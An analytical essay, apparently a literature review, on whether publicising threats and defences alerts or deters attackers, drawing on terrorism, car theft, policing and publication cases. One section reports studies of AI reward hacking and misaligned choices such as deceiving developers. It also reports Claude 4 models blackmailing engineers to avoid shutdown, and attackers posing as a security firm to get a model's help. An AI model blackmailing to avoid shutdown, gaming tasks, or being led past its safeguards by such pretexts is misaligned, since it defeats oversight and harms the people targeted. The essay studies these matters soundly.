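The chemistry magazine that reportedly helped Aum Shinrikyo's chemist illustrates a different danger, that of giving know-how to someone who already intends harm. He was trying to make a nerve agent and found information there about a precursor, a necessary ingredient. If the report is accurate, the magazine helped him with the method, and earlier silence about chemical weapons would not have changed his aim. Aum went on to use nerve agent in 1994 and 1995.

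Like al-Qaeda, Aum had the idea of using anthrax but could not make it work, even though it had much more money and equipment. According to the Combating Terrorism Center article, the cult obtained only a harmless strain that laboratories use to make vaccines. When its members released the material from a Tokyo building in 1993, the liquid was weak and too thick to spread.

After September 2001, inventing terrorist plots became almost a hobby in the American press. Some commentators conclude that publishing such ideas is harmless. Marvin Cetron, a futurist who says he foresaw the September 11 attacks, no longer worries about giving terrorists ideas, because he expects them to think of any attack that he can. Boyd contrasts this with an argument by Elliot Panek, who thought that a large crowd of educated newspaper readers would invent better plots than a small cell. A public contest for the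 best plot would then help terrorists plan attacks. An institute funded by the US Army seems to have shared this worry, since it asked Hollywood writers to imagine attacks but kept the results from the public.

Cetron's view is reasonable for obvious targets such as dams and airports, which any attacker would consider. It is weaker for a combination of facts that only a specialist would put together, even if each fact is already public.

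### When silence is the alert

Keeping quiet can also alert an adversary. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov searched foreign journals for new work on nuclear fission and found that the leading American physicists had stopped publishing on the subject. They had agreed to withhold their results to avoid helping Germany build a bomb. Flyorov correctly inferred from their silence that the United States was secretly working on one, and he wrote to Stalin to urge him to start a Soviet programme. Soviet spies had already reported on British bomb research, so his letter was not the government's only warning.

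Flyorov could draw this inference because he knew the field and what the journals should have contained. A criminal with no scientific training would not have noticed the missing papers. Silence therefore alerts mainly experts and states, while public warnings reach everybody. A sudden stop in publication is also far more revealing than a lack of papers on a subject that never had many. Researchers who withhold results from the start, or who keep publishing harmless work on the same subject, leave a smaller gap for rivals to notice.

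Bostrom's warning that clumsy suppression backfires fits a case from 1979, when the US government sued to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing Howard Morland's article on hydrogen bomb design. Hugh DeWitt, a government physicist, thought the article would have attracted little attention if officials had declined to comment. Seeking the injunction implied that Morland had got something important right.

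### The paper on the milk supply

In 2005 an official at the US Department of Health and Human Services asked the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* to hold back a paper shortly before publication, calling it "a road map for terrorists". The journal had accepted the paper, in which Lawrence Wein and Yifan Liu of Stanford University mathematically modelled what would happen if somebody put botulinum toxin into the milk supply. They estimated that a small quantity could poison 100,000 people if nobody detected it, and Wein later said that more than half of them would probably die.

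The editors delayed briefly to consider the request and then published. Bruce Alberts, the president of the academy, defended the decision by saying that anyone could find all the information useful to terrorists with a simple internet search. Boyd calls this defence spurious. He argues that thinking of an attack is an important part of any plot, and that collecting scattered facts in one place can make them more dangerous. Alberts had answered the charge that the paper supplied know-how, but not the concern that it could give terrorists the idea, since public information is useful only to people who think to look for it.

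A better defence of the paper is that publicity presses those responsible for a weakness to fix it. Laura Donohue, a law professor at Georgetown University, argues that citizens are entitled to know when their milk, water, bridges or hospitals lack security. If the government censors the discussion, she says, the state and private industry face less pressure to change. However, Boyd's account of the dispute ends with publication, so it doesn't show whether dairies or regulators then did anything differently.

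Other public exposures of security weaknesses have had mixed results. Shapiro and Siegel credit a series of reports by the GAO, Congress's audit office, with a key role in overcoming the nuclear industry's resistance to stricter security at power plants. In 2003 the GAO also reported that dishonest buyers could exploit weak licensing rules to get radioactive material. The regulator suspended the licensing programme only four years later, after GAO investigators had set up a sham company and exploited the same weaknesses. Until then, attackers could learn of the weaknesses from the public report, which had done almost nothing for defenders.

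Journalists can use coordinated disclosure too. When ABC News found poor security at research reactors on 25 American campuses in 2005, it told the universities and the government six weeks before the broadcast, which gave them time to improve security. This approach would suit the milk supply less well, because so many companies handle milk that a private warning might soon leak.

### How often does a warning produce an attacker?

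Attackers read what governments publish. In 2010 an al-Qaeda affiliate described its attempt to blow up two cargo aircraft and cited a GAO assessment of how officials inspected cargo. The citation shows the group was interested in the defences around its target, although it may have chosen cargo aircraft before it read the report.

Boyd concedes that the general record does not support his case. Since 2001, writers had publicised weaknesses in many targets without terrorists exploiting them. In October 2002, two gunmen using only a rifle and a converted car killed ten people around Washington and caused enormous fear. Many commentators called the method an ideal template for terrorists, but nobody had copied it in the following eight years. Boyd thinks that people should judge the danger of information in advance and not by recent experience, because a single spectacular attack could change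 that record.

He is partly right, because a quiet period is weak evidence about rare events. If copies of the Washington attacks happened at random, once every two years on average, the chance of eight years without one would be under 2%. If they averaged one every twenty years, the chance would be 67%. The record is therefore good evidence against frequent copying but almost none against rare copying, and even a rare success could be terrible if the attack were biological. But judging in advance still requires some estimate of how likely a disaster is, not just the knowledge that one is possible.

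The few known cases show that warnings can alert bad actors, but not whether a typical warning adds one attacker in a decade or none. Historians learned of al-Zawahiri's reasoning only because he wrote it down and a reporter happened to buy his colleague's computer. Other groups may have taken ideas from warnings without leaving a record. Nobody has counted the many hostile people who saw a warning and ignored it, or who never saw it and went on with a cruder plan.

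### When the reader is an AI system

Language models learn from internet text, including a lot of writing about how AI might deceive or harm people. Some researchers worry that such warnings could produce the behaviour they describe. This version of the argument doesn't require anyone to have a motive already, because the text may shape the model's inclinations as well as its knowledge. Researchers can also test the effect directly by training similar models on different text.

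The proposed mechanism is out-of-context reasoning, in which a model acts on facts from its training that are not in the user's request. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) describes an early example in which researchers trained a model on statements that a fictional chatbot called Pangolin speaks German. When they prompted the model to act as Pangolin, it answered in German. A model trained on thousands of claims that AI systems cheat might cheat when it acts as an AI system.

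In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* (January 2025), Hu, Wright and colleagues tested whether training Anthropic's models on discussion of reward hacking makes them do it more. Reward hacking means earning a high score in a way that violates the intent of the task, such as passing a test by altering it. The team generated one set of documents claiming that Claude, Anthropic's model, often does this, and a second set claiming that it never does. Neither set contained a demonstration. After training on the first set, the largest model's rate of reward hacking rose from 4.7% to 9.1%, and the rate for Haiku, a smaller model, rose from 4.1% to 7.2%. Training on the second set lowered the rates to 3.5% and 2.9%.

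One of the five models did not cheat more after reading that Claude cheats. The most serious behaviour, overwriting the code that graded the model's answers, rose only from 0.02% to 0.09% of attempts. Realistic further training, of the kind that turns a raw model into an assistant, removed this increase, though smaller effects on milder behaviour remained. The team also used up to 150 million tokens (fragments of words) on this one subject, which is roughly the length of a thousand long books and far longer than any single research paper.

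Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) ran a larger experiment in *Alignment Pretraining*, training four 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on about 550 billion tokens. They trained one on ordinary web text and another on the same text with most discussion of AI filtered out. For the other two, they supplemented ordinary text with about 1% of synthetic documents, which described AI systems behaving badly in one case and well in the other. They gave each model scenarios with two possible actions and counted how often it chose the misaligned one, such as deceiving its developers or avoiding shutdown. The synthetic documents covered situations from only one of two groups of questions, so the team could use the other group to test whether any effect spread to situations the documents hadn't covered.

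| Training text | Misaligned choices, questions with matching documents | Misaligned choices, held-back questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misbehaving AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The comparison with filtered text is the best evidence here for the alerting argument, because it involves text that people really wrote. But the filter removed science fiction and ordinary news about AI along with safety research, so we cannot tell from the gap how much of the harm came from warnings. The extra documents about misbehaviour had a small effect that did not spread to the held-back questions, and the model may just have learned the answers in those documents.

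After further training, however, the model trained on the extra documents about misbehaviour chose badly less often than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to train away. In other versions of the experiment, which added the documents only late in the initial training, the increase in bad choices persisted. The models were far smaller than commercial ones and answered simple two-option questions. The team also could not afford to repeat the training runs to measure random variation.

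Anthropic has blamed such text for a problem in its Claude 4 models, which sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional test scenarios to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) argues that safety training had not covered such situations, so the models fell back on expectations about AI that they had most likely learned from science fiction. Training on documents about Claude's intended character and stories about admirable AI systems cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In a statement quoted in Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*, the company was more definite, naming internet text that portrays AI as evil as the original source of the behavior. The experiment shows only that the added documents and stories helped. To show that the text about evil AI caused the blackmail, the team would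 have had to remove it from the training data.

Training on documents is also a limited remedy. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) trained a larger model on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour, because it helps developers find flaws in their tests. The aim was to stop a model that learns to cheat on tasks from becoming untrustworthy in other ways. It did not work, which suggests that a model can learn a claim from documents without that claim determining how it generalises from its own conduct.

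These results don't justify a general silence about AI risk. A forum post from early 2025, *Consider keeping your threat models private*, recommends keeping most discussion public, with exceptions for dangers that are new, hard to think of or especially horrific. This is close to the sensible rule for human readers, but AI developers can also choose what their models read, which nobody can do with terrorists. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) proposes filtering predictions of AI catastrophe out of the training data, and notes that this may make a model less capable. In the experiment by Tice and colleagues, filtering lowered the average score on seven ability tests by about one percentage point.

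## When does transparency deter bad actors?

Publicity that gives somebody the idea of an attack can also put them off, if it shows that attempts usually fail or that the police usually catch whoever is responsible. As a rough rule, somebody attacks if

chance of success × gain > cost of trying + chance of punishment × penalty

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attacker values success at 100 and expects to succeed half the time. An attempt uses resources worth 10, and the attacker sees a 20% chance of a punishment as bad as losing 100. The expected gain of 50 exceeds the expected loss of 30, so the attacker goes ahead. The attacker would be deterred by learning either that the chance of success is only 20%, which cuts the expected gain to 20, or that the chance of punishment is 50%, which raises the expected loss to 60.

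Strategists call these two routes deterrence by denial and deterrence by punishment. Transparency can also deter developers who are reckless but don't intend any attack. A company whose carelessness is exposed may lose customers, face lawsuits and give regulators a reason to act.

All three routes work by changing beliefs, but sometimes the truth would encourage bad actors. If fraudsters think a bank catches half of all attempts when it catches one in fifty, an honest report would invite more fraud. Authorities therefore have a reason to bluff. *A Theory of Optimal Random Crackdowns* (Eeckhout, Persico and Todd, 2010) describes a view in criminology that police crackdowns work by leading criminals to overestimate the risk of detection. One proponent of this view, Lawrence Sherman, recommended that police publicise a crackdown heavily and then scale it back in secret, but he warned that the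 bluff would stop working if police used it too often.

### Should the police announce where they are?

An authority that doesn't want to bluff still has to choose how much to reveal. In *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test*, Lazear (2006) studied this choice mainly for exams, asking whether a school should tell pupils exactly what a test will cover or leave them to prepare for everything. He used police patrols on a road as an analogy.

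Suppose police patrol 20% of a road and the fine for speeding is 100. If the patrols are hidden, the expected fine for speeding is 20 on every stretch, so a driver who gains 15 from speeding slows down along the whole road, while one who gains 30 still speeds. If the police announce where they are, speeding brings a fine of 100 on the patrolled fifth of the road and no fine elsewhere, so both drivers slow down only on the patrolled part.

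Which policy is better depends on how much different drivers gain from speeding. As long as nobody gains more than 100, announced patrols prevent a fifth of all speeding. Hidden patrols prevent all speeding by drivers who gain less than 20, and none by the rest. So if drivers would otherwise speed equally often, hidden patrols prevent more speeding when more than a fifth of drivers gain less than 20.

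With more police, hiding the patrols would work better. If hidden patrols covered half the road, the expected penalty would be 50 everywhere, enough to deter both drivers. This fits Lazear's conclusion that announcing enforcement makes sense when detection is expensive. For exams, he recommends publishing the exact requirements for pupils who find learning hard and keeping them vaguer for more able pupils.

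Eeckhout and colleagues give a starker example. Out of 100 people, 50 would never commit a crime, and the other 50 will commit one unless they are certain that the police will catch them. The police can check only 50 people. If they pick people at random, nobody is certain of being checked, so all 50 potential offenders commit crimes. If they announce that they will check everybody with brown eyes and nobody with blue eyes, and each group contains 25 potential offenders, only the 25 with blue eyes commit crimes.

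The example depends on people being unable to change their eye colour. Criminals can often avoid announced enforcement by choosing another road or another victim. Similarly, if a company that makes DNA to order announces that it screens every order for known pathogens, a determined buyer could look for a supplier that doesn't. Announced, concentrated enforcement therefore works best where everyone has to go through the same checkpoint.

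### When protection reveals a weak target

Visible protection can also reveal what the defender knows. Powell (2007), in *Allocating Defensive Resources with Private Information about Vulnerability*, modelled a defender who knows how vulnerable its sites are and an attacker who doesn't but can see where the defender spends money.

Guarding a weak site makes it safer but can also reveal that it is weak, as a simplified example with invented numbers shows. Two sites are worth 100 each. An attack would succeed 80% of the time at the weak site and 40% of the time at the strong one. The defender has enough guards to lower the success rate by 20 percentage points at one site or by 10 points at both. If all the guards go to the weak site, its rate falls to 60%. But an attacker who understands the defender's reasoning will infer that the guarded site is the weak one and attack it anyway, because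 60% is still better than 40%, so the expected loss is 60. If the defender divides the guards equally, the rates are 70% and 30% and the attacker has to guess, so the expected loss is 50.

Revealing which site was weak can become worthwhile if that site is much easier to improve than the other. Suppose sending all the guards there cuts its rate by 50 points, to 30%, and sending half cuts it by 25. If all the guards go to the weak site, the attacker targets the other one and the expected loss is 40. Splitting the guards evenly gives rates of 55% and 30%, and an average loss of 42.5.

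Powell reached a similar conclusion more generally. When more vulnerable sites are at least as hard to improve as the others, the need for secrecy usually outweighs the need for protection, and the defender should divide its spending the same way regardless of which sites are actually vulnerable. When vulnerable sites are easier to improve, protecting them openly may be better.

The result suggests that if an AI company visibly monitors questions about one kind of cyberattack much more closely than all others, it may reveal that its model is unusually good at that kind of attack. The company could reveal less by monitoring several dangerous subjects with the same visible strictness, though this would cost more and inconvenience more legitimate users.

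Even a defender with nothing to hide has to consider where deterred attackers will go instead. *Choosing What to Protect* (2005) models an attacker who sees how a defender has spread its resources over several locations, and a defender who doesn't know which location the attacker prefers. In this model, defending one location more heavily makes an attack on the others more likely. The defender can use this to steer the attacker, and its best plan sometimes leaves a location undefended.

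An AI company's safeguards may drive criminals to a competitor or to an open-weight model. The company's records will then show a success even if the total amount of crime hasn't changed. The company has little reason to count the attacks it diverts, but a government has to care about total crime.

### Hidden and visible car trackers

Car theft provides some of the best evidence on these questions, because the same device was secret in one country and public in another. Lojack is a small radio transmitter hidden in a car. Police switch it on remotely after a theft and follow the signal. Nothing on the outside shows that a car has one.

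*Measuring Positive Externalities from Unobservable Victim Precaution* (Ayres and Levitt, 1998) found that car theft fell sharply in US cities when Lojack became available. Thefts fell by 50% in Boston and 35% in Newark, according to NBER's *Lojack Benefits All Car Owners in its Area* (1997), and the study estimated that every three devices in a central city prevented one theft a year. Only about 1.5% to 2% of cars had the device, according to *Deterrence and Displacement in Auto Theft* (Gonzalez-Navarro, 2008). Thieves couldn't tell which cars had it, so they became warier of all cars, and the owners who bought it received less than a tenth of the total benefit.

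Even a 2% risk per theft may deter professional car thieves, because they steal many cars. If one car in 50 has a tracker, somebody who steals 50 in a year has about a 64% chance of taking at least one with a tracker. Likewise, a low chance of detection may deter a fraudster who misuses an AI model every day, but it would do much less to deter somebody who needs the model only once, for a catastrophic attack.

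Deterrence explains only part of the drop in thefts. Police made arrests three times as often when a stolen car had Lojack, and in Los Angeles the trackers led them to 53 workshops that were breaking up stolen cars for parts. Some thefts therefore stopped because the thieves were in prison or had lost their buyers. Other changes in the cities may also explain some of the decline, since this wasn't an experiment. But rates of other crimes hardly changed, so better policing in general is a less likely explanation.

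In Mexico, Ford installed the Lojack tracking system in certain new models in four states, and its dealers advertised which models had it. Gonzalez-Navarro (2013), in *Deterrence and Geographical Externalities in Auto Theft*, used insurers' theft reports from 1999 to 2004 to compare theft risk before and after Lojack was introduced. The risk fell by 48% for the protected cars, or about 119 fewer thefts a year, but thefts of the same models rose by about 22 a year in states without Lojack. Thieves apparently wanted parts for particular models and went to other states to get them. There was no clear sign that they switched to other models.

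Visible protection reduced theft overall by about 97 cars a year, although some owners elsewhere suffered more thefts. The US evidence supports announcing that a defence exists while hiding which targets have it. The Mexican evidence shows that revealing which targets are protected can still be worthwhile when thieves cannot easily switch to unprotected ones.

A study of visible police guards in Buenos Aires found a more local effect. After a terrorist attack on the city's main Jewish centre in July 1994, police gave every Jewish institution 24-hour protection, so the guards' locations did not depend on local levels of car theft. Di Tella and Schargrodsky (2004) found that car theft fell a great deal where the guards stood but did not change appreciably outside that narrow area. There was therefore no clear evidence that the guards drove thieves into the surrounding streets.

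### Announced and unpredictable checks on the road

Police in the Belgian province of East Flanders sometimes told drivers which section of a motorway they would monitor with radar, and roughly when, and sometimes used radar without warning. They made the schedule at least a month in advance and rotated it fairly mechanically, so it didn't respond to sudden changes in how fast people drove. Eeckhout and colleagues used data from 2000 to 2003 on about 6.5 million cars.

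Announcing speed checks reduced the share of drivers who were speeding by between 1.9% and 18.7%, depending on the road and the statistical model. These are relative reductions, and only about 3% to 5% of drivers were speeding without an announcement. On one road, after allowing for traffic, holidays and similar factors, the share fell from 5.0% to 4.6%. Eeckhout and colleagues estimated that issuing another 10,000 tickets through announced checks would deter about 4,000 speeders.

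The study doesn't isolate the effect of the announcement, because enforcement was also much heavier during announced periods. A driver had a 20% to 24% chance of passing a working radar during those periods, compared with 0.8% to 1.7% otherwise. A direct test of Lazear's question would keep the amount of monitoring constant and vary only whether the police announced it.

Drivers also had little reason to avoid the checks. The alternative was a slower country road, and slowing down by 20 km/h over a 40 km section added only about three minutes to the trip. A hacker can usually switch targets more easily than these drivers could switch roads.

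Fixed checkpoints may not deter drunk drivers who can easily switch to another road. *The Efficient Deployment of Police Resources* (Duflo, Banerjee and Keniston, 2019) reports a randomised trial run with the state police in Rajasthan, India. Some police stations put their checkpoints on the one road where they expected to catch the most drunk drivers. Others rotated them at random among the three roads where they expected to catch the most, and a control group ran no campaign. Rotating checkpoints reduced night-time accidents by 17% and night-time deaths by 25%, while fixed checkpoints had no significant effect.

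After the first two weeks, officers at the fixed checkpoints caught slightly fewer drunk drivers than those at the rotating ones, even though the fixed checkpoints had the better location. Drivers seem to have learned where the fixed checkpoints were and taken another road. The fall in accidents under the rotating system lasted at least 90 days after the campaign ended, perhaps because drivers couldn't easily tell that it had stopped.

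The trial tested predictability and did not include announced checks, but Duflo and colleagues simulated an announcement that a campaign was starting. The announcement had a moderate effect given what drivers in Rajasthan believed at the time. If drivers had learned from repeated campaigns to expect what the police actually do, the same announcement would have ended drunk driving in the simulation, so a threat is more persuasive when the authority making it has a record of carrying it out.

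### Misuse reports and account bans

AI developers have started to build such a record. Anthropic and OpenAI publish reports on people who have misused their models, describing what the users attempted and how the company stopped them. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that it had banned accounts belonging to a group it judged to be working for the Chinese state. The group had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations and had broken into a few.

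When a company publishes a report on an attack, other attackers learn that it is watching and that it shares what it finds. The report may also make the attackers' existing methods useless. *The High Price of the Silence of Cyberwar*, a post on the Shostack + Friends Blog, argues that a defender who regularly publishes attackers' tools and internet addresses forces them to replace those tools, which makes that defender more expensive to attack than others. To avoid revealing exactly what it has noticed, the defender would keep a random 20% to 50% of attacks secret and publish the rest after a random delay, once it had cleaned up the damage.

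A reader of the blog objected that one published attack can reveal a general weakness. If a company admits that a common kind of flaw let somebody into one of its products, attackers may try the same flaw on its other products before it can fix them all. Anthropic's report had a similar drawback. It disclosed that the attackers had posed as a legitimate security firm to get the model's help. This warned other developers but also showed other attackers that the trick had worked.

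The punishment is usually mild too. A car thief caught by a tracker can go to prison, whereas a banned user loses an account. If a replacement costs $20 and the company bans nine criminals in ten, the expected penalty is $18, which is trivial to someone running a profitable fraud. Bans would deter more if the company made new accounts hard to get, for example by checking identities, or if it passed evidence to the police. Even then, some attackers use false identities or stolen accounts, and investigators may never learn who they are.

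State hackers can be easier to identify because large campaigns leave more traces, but the government that employs them also protects them. Naming them publicly may embarrass that government or justify sanctions, but it seldom puts anyone in prison. A terrorist who expects to die in an attack has even less to fear from punishment, though evidence that the attack will fail may still have some deterrent effect.

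It is hard to tell how many people these reports have deterred. A company can see that a kind of misuse has become less common on its own service, but not whether the users gave up or moved to a model that nobody monitors. The car-theft studies could measure such displacement because insurers recorded thefts of both protected and unprotected cars, but there is no comparable record of AI misuse.

### Publishing the threshold

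Explaining how a company detects misuse may make the threat of getting caught more believable, but it also helps people avoid detection. For example, if users learn that a monitoring system flags any account that asks more than 20 suspicious questions in a day, a group with five accounts can ask 100 without being flagged.

During the Belgian study, the motorway limit was 120 km/h, but police didn't systematically issue tickets below 136. Announcing that margin would have encouraged people to drive at 135. In a suburb of Prague where the city had never disclosed a similar margin, drivers did not bunch just below the top of it. This is weak evidence that secrecy kept people from exploiting the margin, since nobody tested how drivers would have behaved if they had known about it.

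Computer security specialists have long distrusted this sort of secrecy, often despite industry pressure, according to *The Pitfalls of “Security by Obscurity”* (2025). A secret threshold also makes it hard for outsiders to check whether a company enforces its own rules.

Whether to publish a threshold depends on what people do to stay below it. A driver who keeps to the published speed limit is doing what the police want, so publicity helps. A group that stays below a developer's threshold by spreading its activity across five accounts is still doing what the developer wants to prevent. A developer can therefore publish what it forbids, what happens to offenders and how often it detects them, while showing the exact triggers only to independent testers.

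### Exposing a reckless developer

Attackers can hide behind false identities, but a company that sells an AI model has an address, a reputation and usually some money. Exposure is therefore more promising against reckless developers than against criminals, but those who might punish a developer need more than the facts. Customers need an alternative product and a reason to care about harm to other people. Courts need someone with the right to sue and evidence linking the harm to the developer. Regulators need legal powers, which audit and reporting laws may provide.

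US nuclear plant owners gave in after critical public reports, but they couldn't easily leave the country or operate anonymously. Someone who removes the safeguards from an open-weight model and posts it under a false name can do both, and has no customers to lose.

Exposing a model's weak safeguards can also attract criminals. If an evaluator reports that one company's model refuses far fewer dangerous requests than competing models, criminals may start using it even as responsible buyers leave. Coordinated disclosure would reduce that risk.

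Another difficulty is that regulators and courts often depend on the company for the facts. Shapiro and Siegel describe how John Moteff and Gina Stevens, of the Congressional Research Service, analyzed a similar problem with private firms that run critical infrastructure. Firms are more willing to tell the government about their weaknesses if the law protects them from liability, but that protection makes them less likely to fix the weaknesses they have disclosed. An AI developer faces much the same incentives. It may run fewer tests if every bad result could be used in a lawsuit, and it may ignore bad results if none could.

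One possible compromise is to spare developers a penalty for promptly disclosing a dangerous failure, but hold them liable if they then do nothing about it. This would keep some pressure on them to make repairs, though it wouldn't reveal problems they had chosen not to look for.

### Deterrence between states

States can try to deter one another from building dangerous AI. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) considers a state that races to develop superintelligence, which it defines as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. The state's rivals have a motive to sabotage the project, because the system would endanger everyone if the state lost control of it, and might let the state dominate them if it kept control. They could covertly degrade the model's training or physically damage the data centres. A state that expects this may decide not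 to race.

Hendrycks and colleagues call the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after mutual assured destruction in nuclear strategy, and they think the leading AI powers are already in it. It is mainly deterrence by denial, since the threat is that the project will fail.

The threat of sabotage depends on rivals being able to see the project. Suppose a state would gain 100 from a successful project and lose 150 from a sabotaged one, and rivals who discover the project manage to sabotage it half the time. If they have a 30% chance of discovering it, the chance of sabotage is 15%, and the project has an expected value of 0.85 × 100 − 0.15 × 150 = 62.5. If better visibility raises their chance of discovery to 90% and nothing else changes, the chance of sabotage rises to 45% and the expected value falls to −12.5, so the state would do better not to start the project.

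A cautious state benefits from visibility too. Rivals who can't tell an ordinary commercial data centre from one used in a bid for dominance may attack the wrong one. And if a state expects sabotage whatever it does, it gains nothing by holding back. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore recommend making data centres transparent, communicating the steps of escalation clearly, and building AI infrastructure far from cities.

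States will struggle to see enough of a rival's AI project. Satellites can photograph a data centre, but not the software running inside it. Inspectors who examined the software might learn how to copy it, yet under the same strategy states are supposed to guard the weights of their best models against theft. If a state publishes the point at which it would begin sabotage, a rival can stop just short of it, as with any published threshold. The three writers acknowledge that technical fixes alone can't solve several problems, including how to define thresholds, watch rival projects and adapt verification as AI changes.

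The nuclear comparison is also weaker on transparency. The Shostack blog credits public knowledge of each side's arsenal, and open debate about strategy, with helping the world survive the Cold War. A country can show off a missile without making it less dangerous, but if it reveals the software flaw through which it could enter a rival's data centre, the rival will repair the flaw. States that rely on cyber sabotage must therefore ask others to believe in a weapon they can't display. They could threaten an air strike instead, but that carries a much greater risk of war.

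Hendrycks and colleagues do not expect this kind of deterrence to stop terrorists, so they propose limiting terrorists' capabilities by tracking advanced chips, protecting model weights and requiring safeguards against misuse.

### What to disclose

The table below lists the likely effects of different disclosures and marks whether each judgement is based on evidence or reasoning. Most of the evidence comes from ordinary crime or software, so applying it to AI misuse requires further reasoning.

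| What the public learns | Alerting effect | Deterrent effect |
|---|---|---|
| That a danger exists | Can lead a hostile group to a new method. **Evidence:** al-Zawahiri's 1999 message, a single case | Little by itself. **Reasoning** |
| That defences exist, but not where | Probably small, unless it marks a target as valuable. **Reasoning** | Can be large for repeat offenders who fear arrest. **Evidence:** hidden car trackers in US cities |
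| Which targets have defences | Sends some attackers to other targets. **Evidence:** car thefts in Mexico, though not in Buenos Aires | Large at the protected targets. **Evidence:** both places |
| How detection works | Few new attackers, but existing ones can evade it. **Evidence, indirect:** fixed checkpoints in Rajasthan | May make the threat more believable. **Reasoning** |
| Past arrests or failures | May pass on a method, or show what to avoid. **Reasoning** | Probably real for arrests, weak for account bans. **Reasoning** |
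| The technical method | Attacks start earlier and reach more targets, with a similar total. **Evidence:** full disclosure of software flaws | None directly, though attackers also stop sooner, probably because of repairs. **Evidence** for the timing, **reasoning** for the cause |

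## How well does withholding information work?

Withholding a technical method usually delays its spread but seldom stops it permanently. The length of the delay varies greatly between cases, as does how much withholding hinders people trying to prevent harm. A useful comparison also covers what the researchers withheld, from whom, and for how long.

### Fission papers, 1939–46

In early 1939 physicists learned that a uranium nucleus could split. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist in New York, saw that this might lead to a bomb if each split released enough neutrons to cause more splits. In February he began asking colleagues in the United States and France to keep their neutron measurements out of the journals, where German physicists would read them. Enrico Fermi reluctantly agreed. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris, one of the handful whose cooperation Szilard needed, refused and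 published in March and April, so the Americans published too. Szilard's first attempt had lasted about six weeks. Within days of the April paper, German scientists were writing to their government about the uses of fission, including explosives.

A second attempt began in 1940, when war had changed most physicists' minds. Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, organised a committee to review papers on fission before American journals printed them. If the committee asked for a delay, the journal recorded when the paper had arrived so that its authors would still get credit for being first. Several of these papers appeared only in 1946, long after government secrecy had replaced voluntary secrecy.

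Fermi and Szilard's decision to withhold their finding that very pure graphite would work in a reactor may have greatly hindered the German nuclear project. In Germany, Walther Bothe tested less pure graphite in 1941 and concluded that graphite would not work. The German project relied on scarce heavy water instead and never built a working reactor. Some historians think German officials knew about the impurities and rejected graphite because purifying it would cost too much. If so, withholding the American result mattered less than many people believe.

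Secrecy did defenders little harm in this case. Nobody had a defence against nuclear bombs for the papers to improve, and the Allied project could recruit the physicists who needed the results. The main drawback was that the silence alerted Flyorov in the Soviet Union.

### The bird flu papers, 2011–12

In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. They submitted papers to *Science* and *Nature*. That December the US National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity recommended that the journals publish the conclusions but leave out the methods and details needed to repeat the work. Scientists and health officials with a good reason to see the full text would receive it separately.

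Nobody had a workable way to share the details only with people who qualified to see them. Officials would have had to decide who qualified in dozens of countries, and then stop hundreds of readers from passing the details on. Export controls and freedom-of-information laws made this even harder. In February 2012, participants at a World Health Organization meeting favoured publishing in full after a delay. In March the US board reviewed revised papers and reversed its position, unanimously for Kawaoka's and by 12 votes to 6 for Fouchier's. *Nature* published in May and *Science* in June, so the restriction had lasted between four and six months.

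Some of the information had also spread before the board gave its advice. Fouchier had described his findings at a conference in September 2011, three months earlier, and reviewers and colleagues had read drafts. The dispute then made the work famous, so anybody who might have wanted such a virus could learn that it was possible. The details stayed out of print for only half a year.

Withholding the information delayed defenders in learning which genetic changes to look for in wild birds and poultry. How much that mattered is debatable, because many countries where H5N1 was circulating collected and sequenced samples too slowly to use a list of those changes. Flu researchers also agreed in January 2012 to pause this type of experiment for 60 days, and the pause lasted a year. The episode also damaged trust. Michael Osterholm, a board member who had voted against publishing Fouchier's paper,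 complained that officials had arranged the March meeting to produce the result it did.

### GPT-2, 2019

GPT-2 could write a fairly convincing news story from a short prompt, and OpenAI feared that people would use it to produce false ones in bulk. In February 2019 OpenAI released the smallest of four versions and withheld the three larger ones, the training data and the training code. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019), in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, report that OpenAI gave four research institutions early access after what they call extensive negotiation. Everyone else, including most academics, had to wait.

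OpenAI released the largest version of GPT-2 after nearly nine months, but an attacker would not have had to wait that long. Shevlane estimates in *The Artefacts of Intelligence* that a comparable model became available for download after four to seven months. The training data came from public web pages, and the computing power cost $25,000 to $50,000, though Google's cloud service was giving it to some people free. In August two graduate students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published a copy of the largest model, partly to show that it could be done. In September the software company Salesforce released a slightly larger model whose output was easier to steer. Critics had argued that GPT-2 would be of little use to propagandists partly because its output was hard to steer.

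Much of the burden of withholding models fell on researchers who wanted to build defences. Rowan Zellers, who led the Grover project on machine-written fake news, told Shevlane that withholding them was the biggest danger, because researchers would have no answer when adversaries built their own. He gave Grover's largest version to researchers who emailed him, but his vetting consisted mainly of a Google search for their names.

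It is hard to show that delaying GPT-2's release prevented any harm. OpenAI monitored online forums and found people talking about misusing the model, but few plans and no sign that anyone was building a tool. Solaiman and colleagues attribute the talk to press coverage of the announcement. The talk had died down by mid-May, and the people involved seemed to know little about machine learning. The announcement thus alerted a few people to the potential for misuse but produced no attackers that OpenAI could see, though a state agency would not have discussed its plans on a public forum.

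Preventing immediate harm was only part of the purpose. A senior employee told Shevlane that the decision was partly symbolic. He thought that if the field didn't start changing its publication habits while the stakes were low, it would not be ready in five years.

### AI-designed toxins, 2023–25

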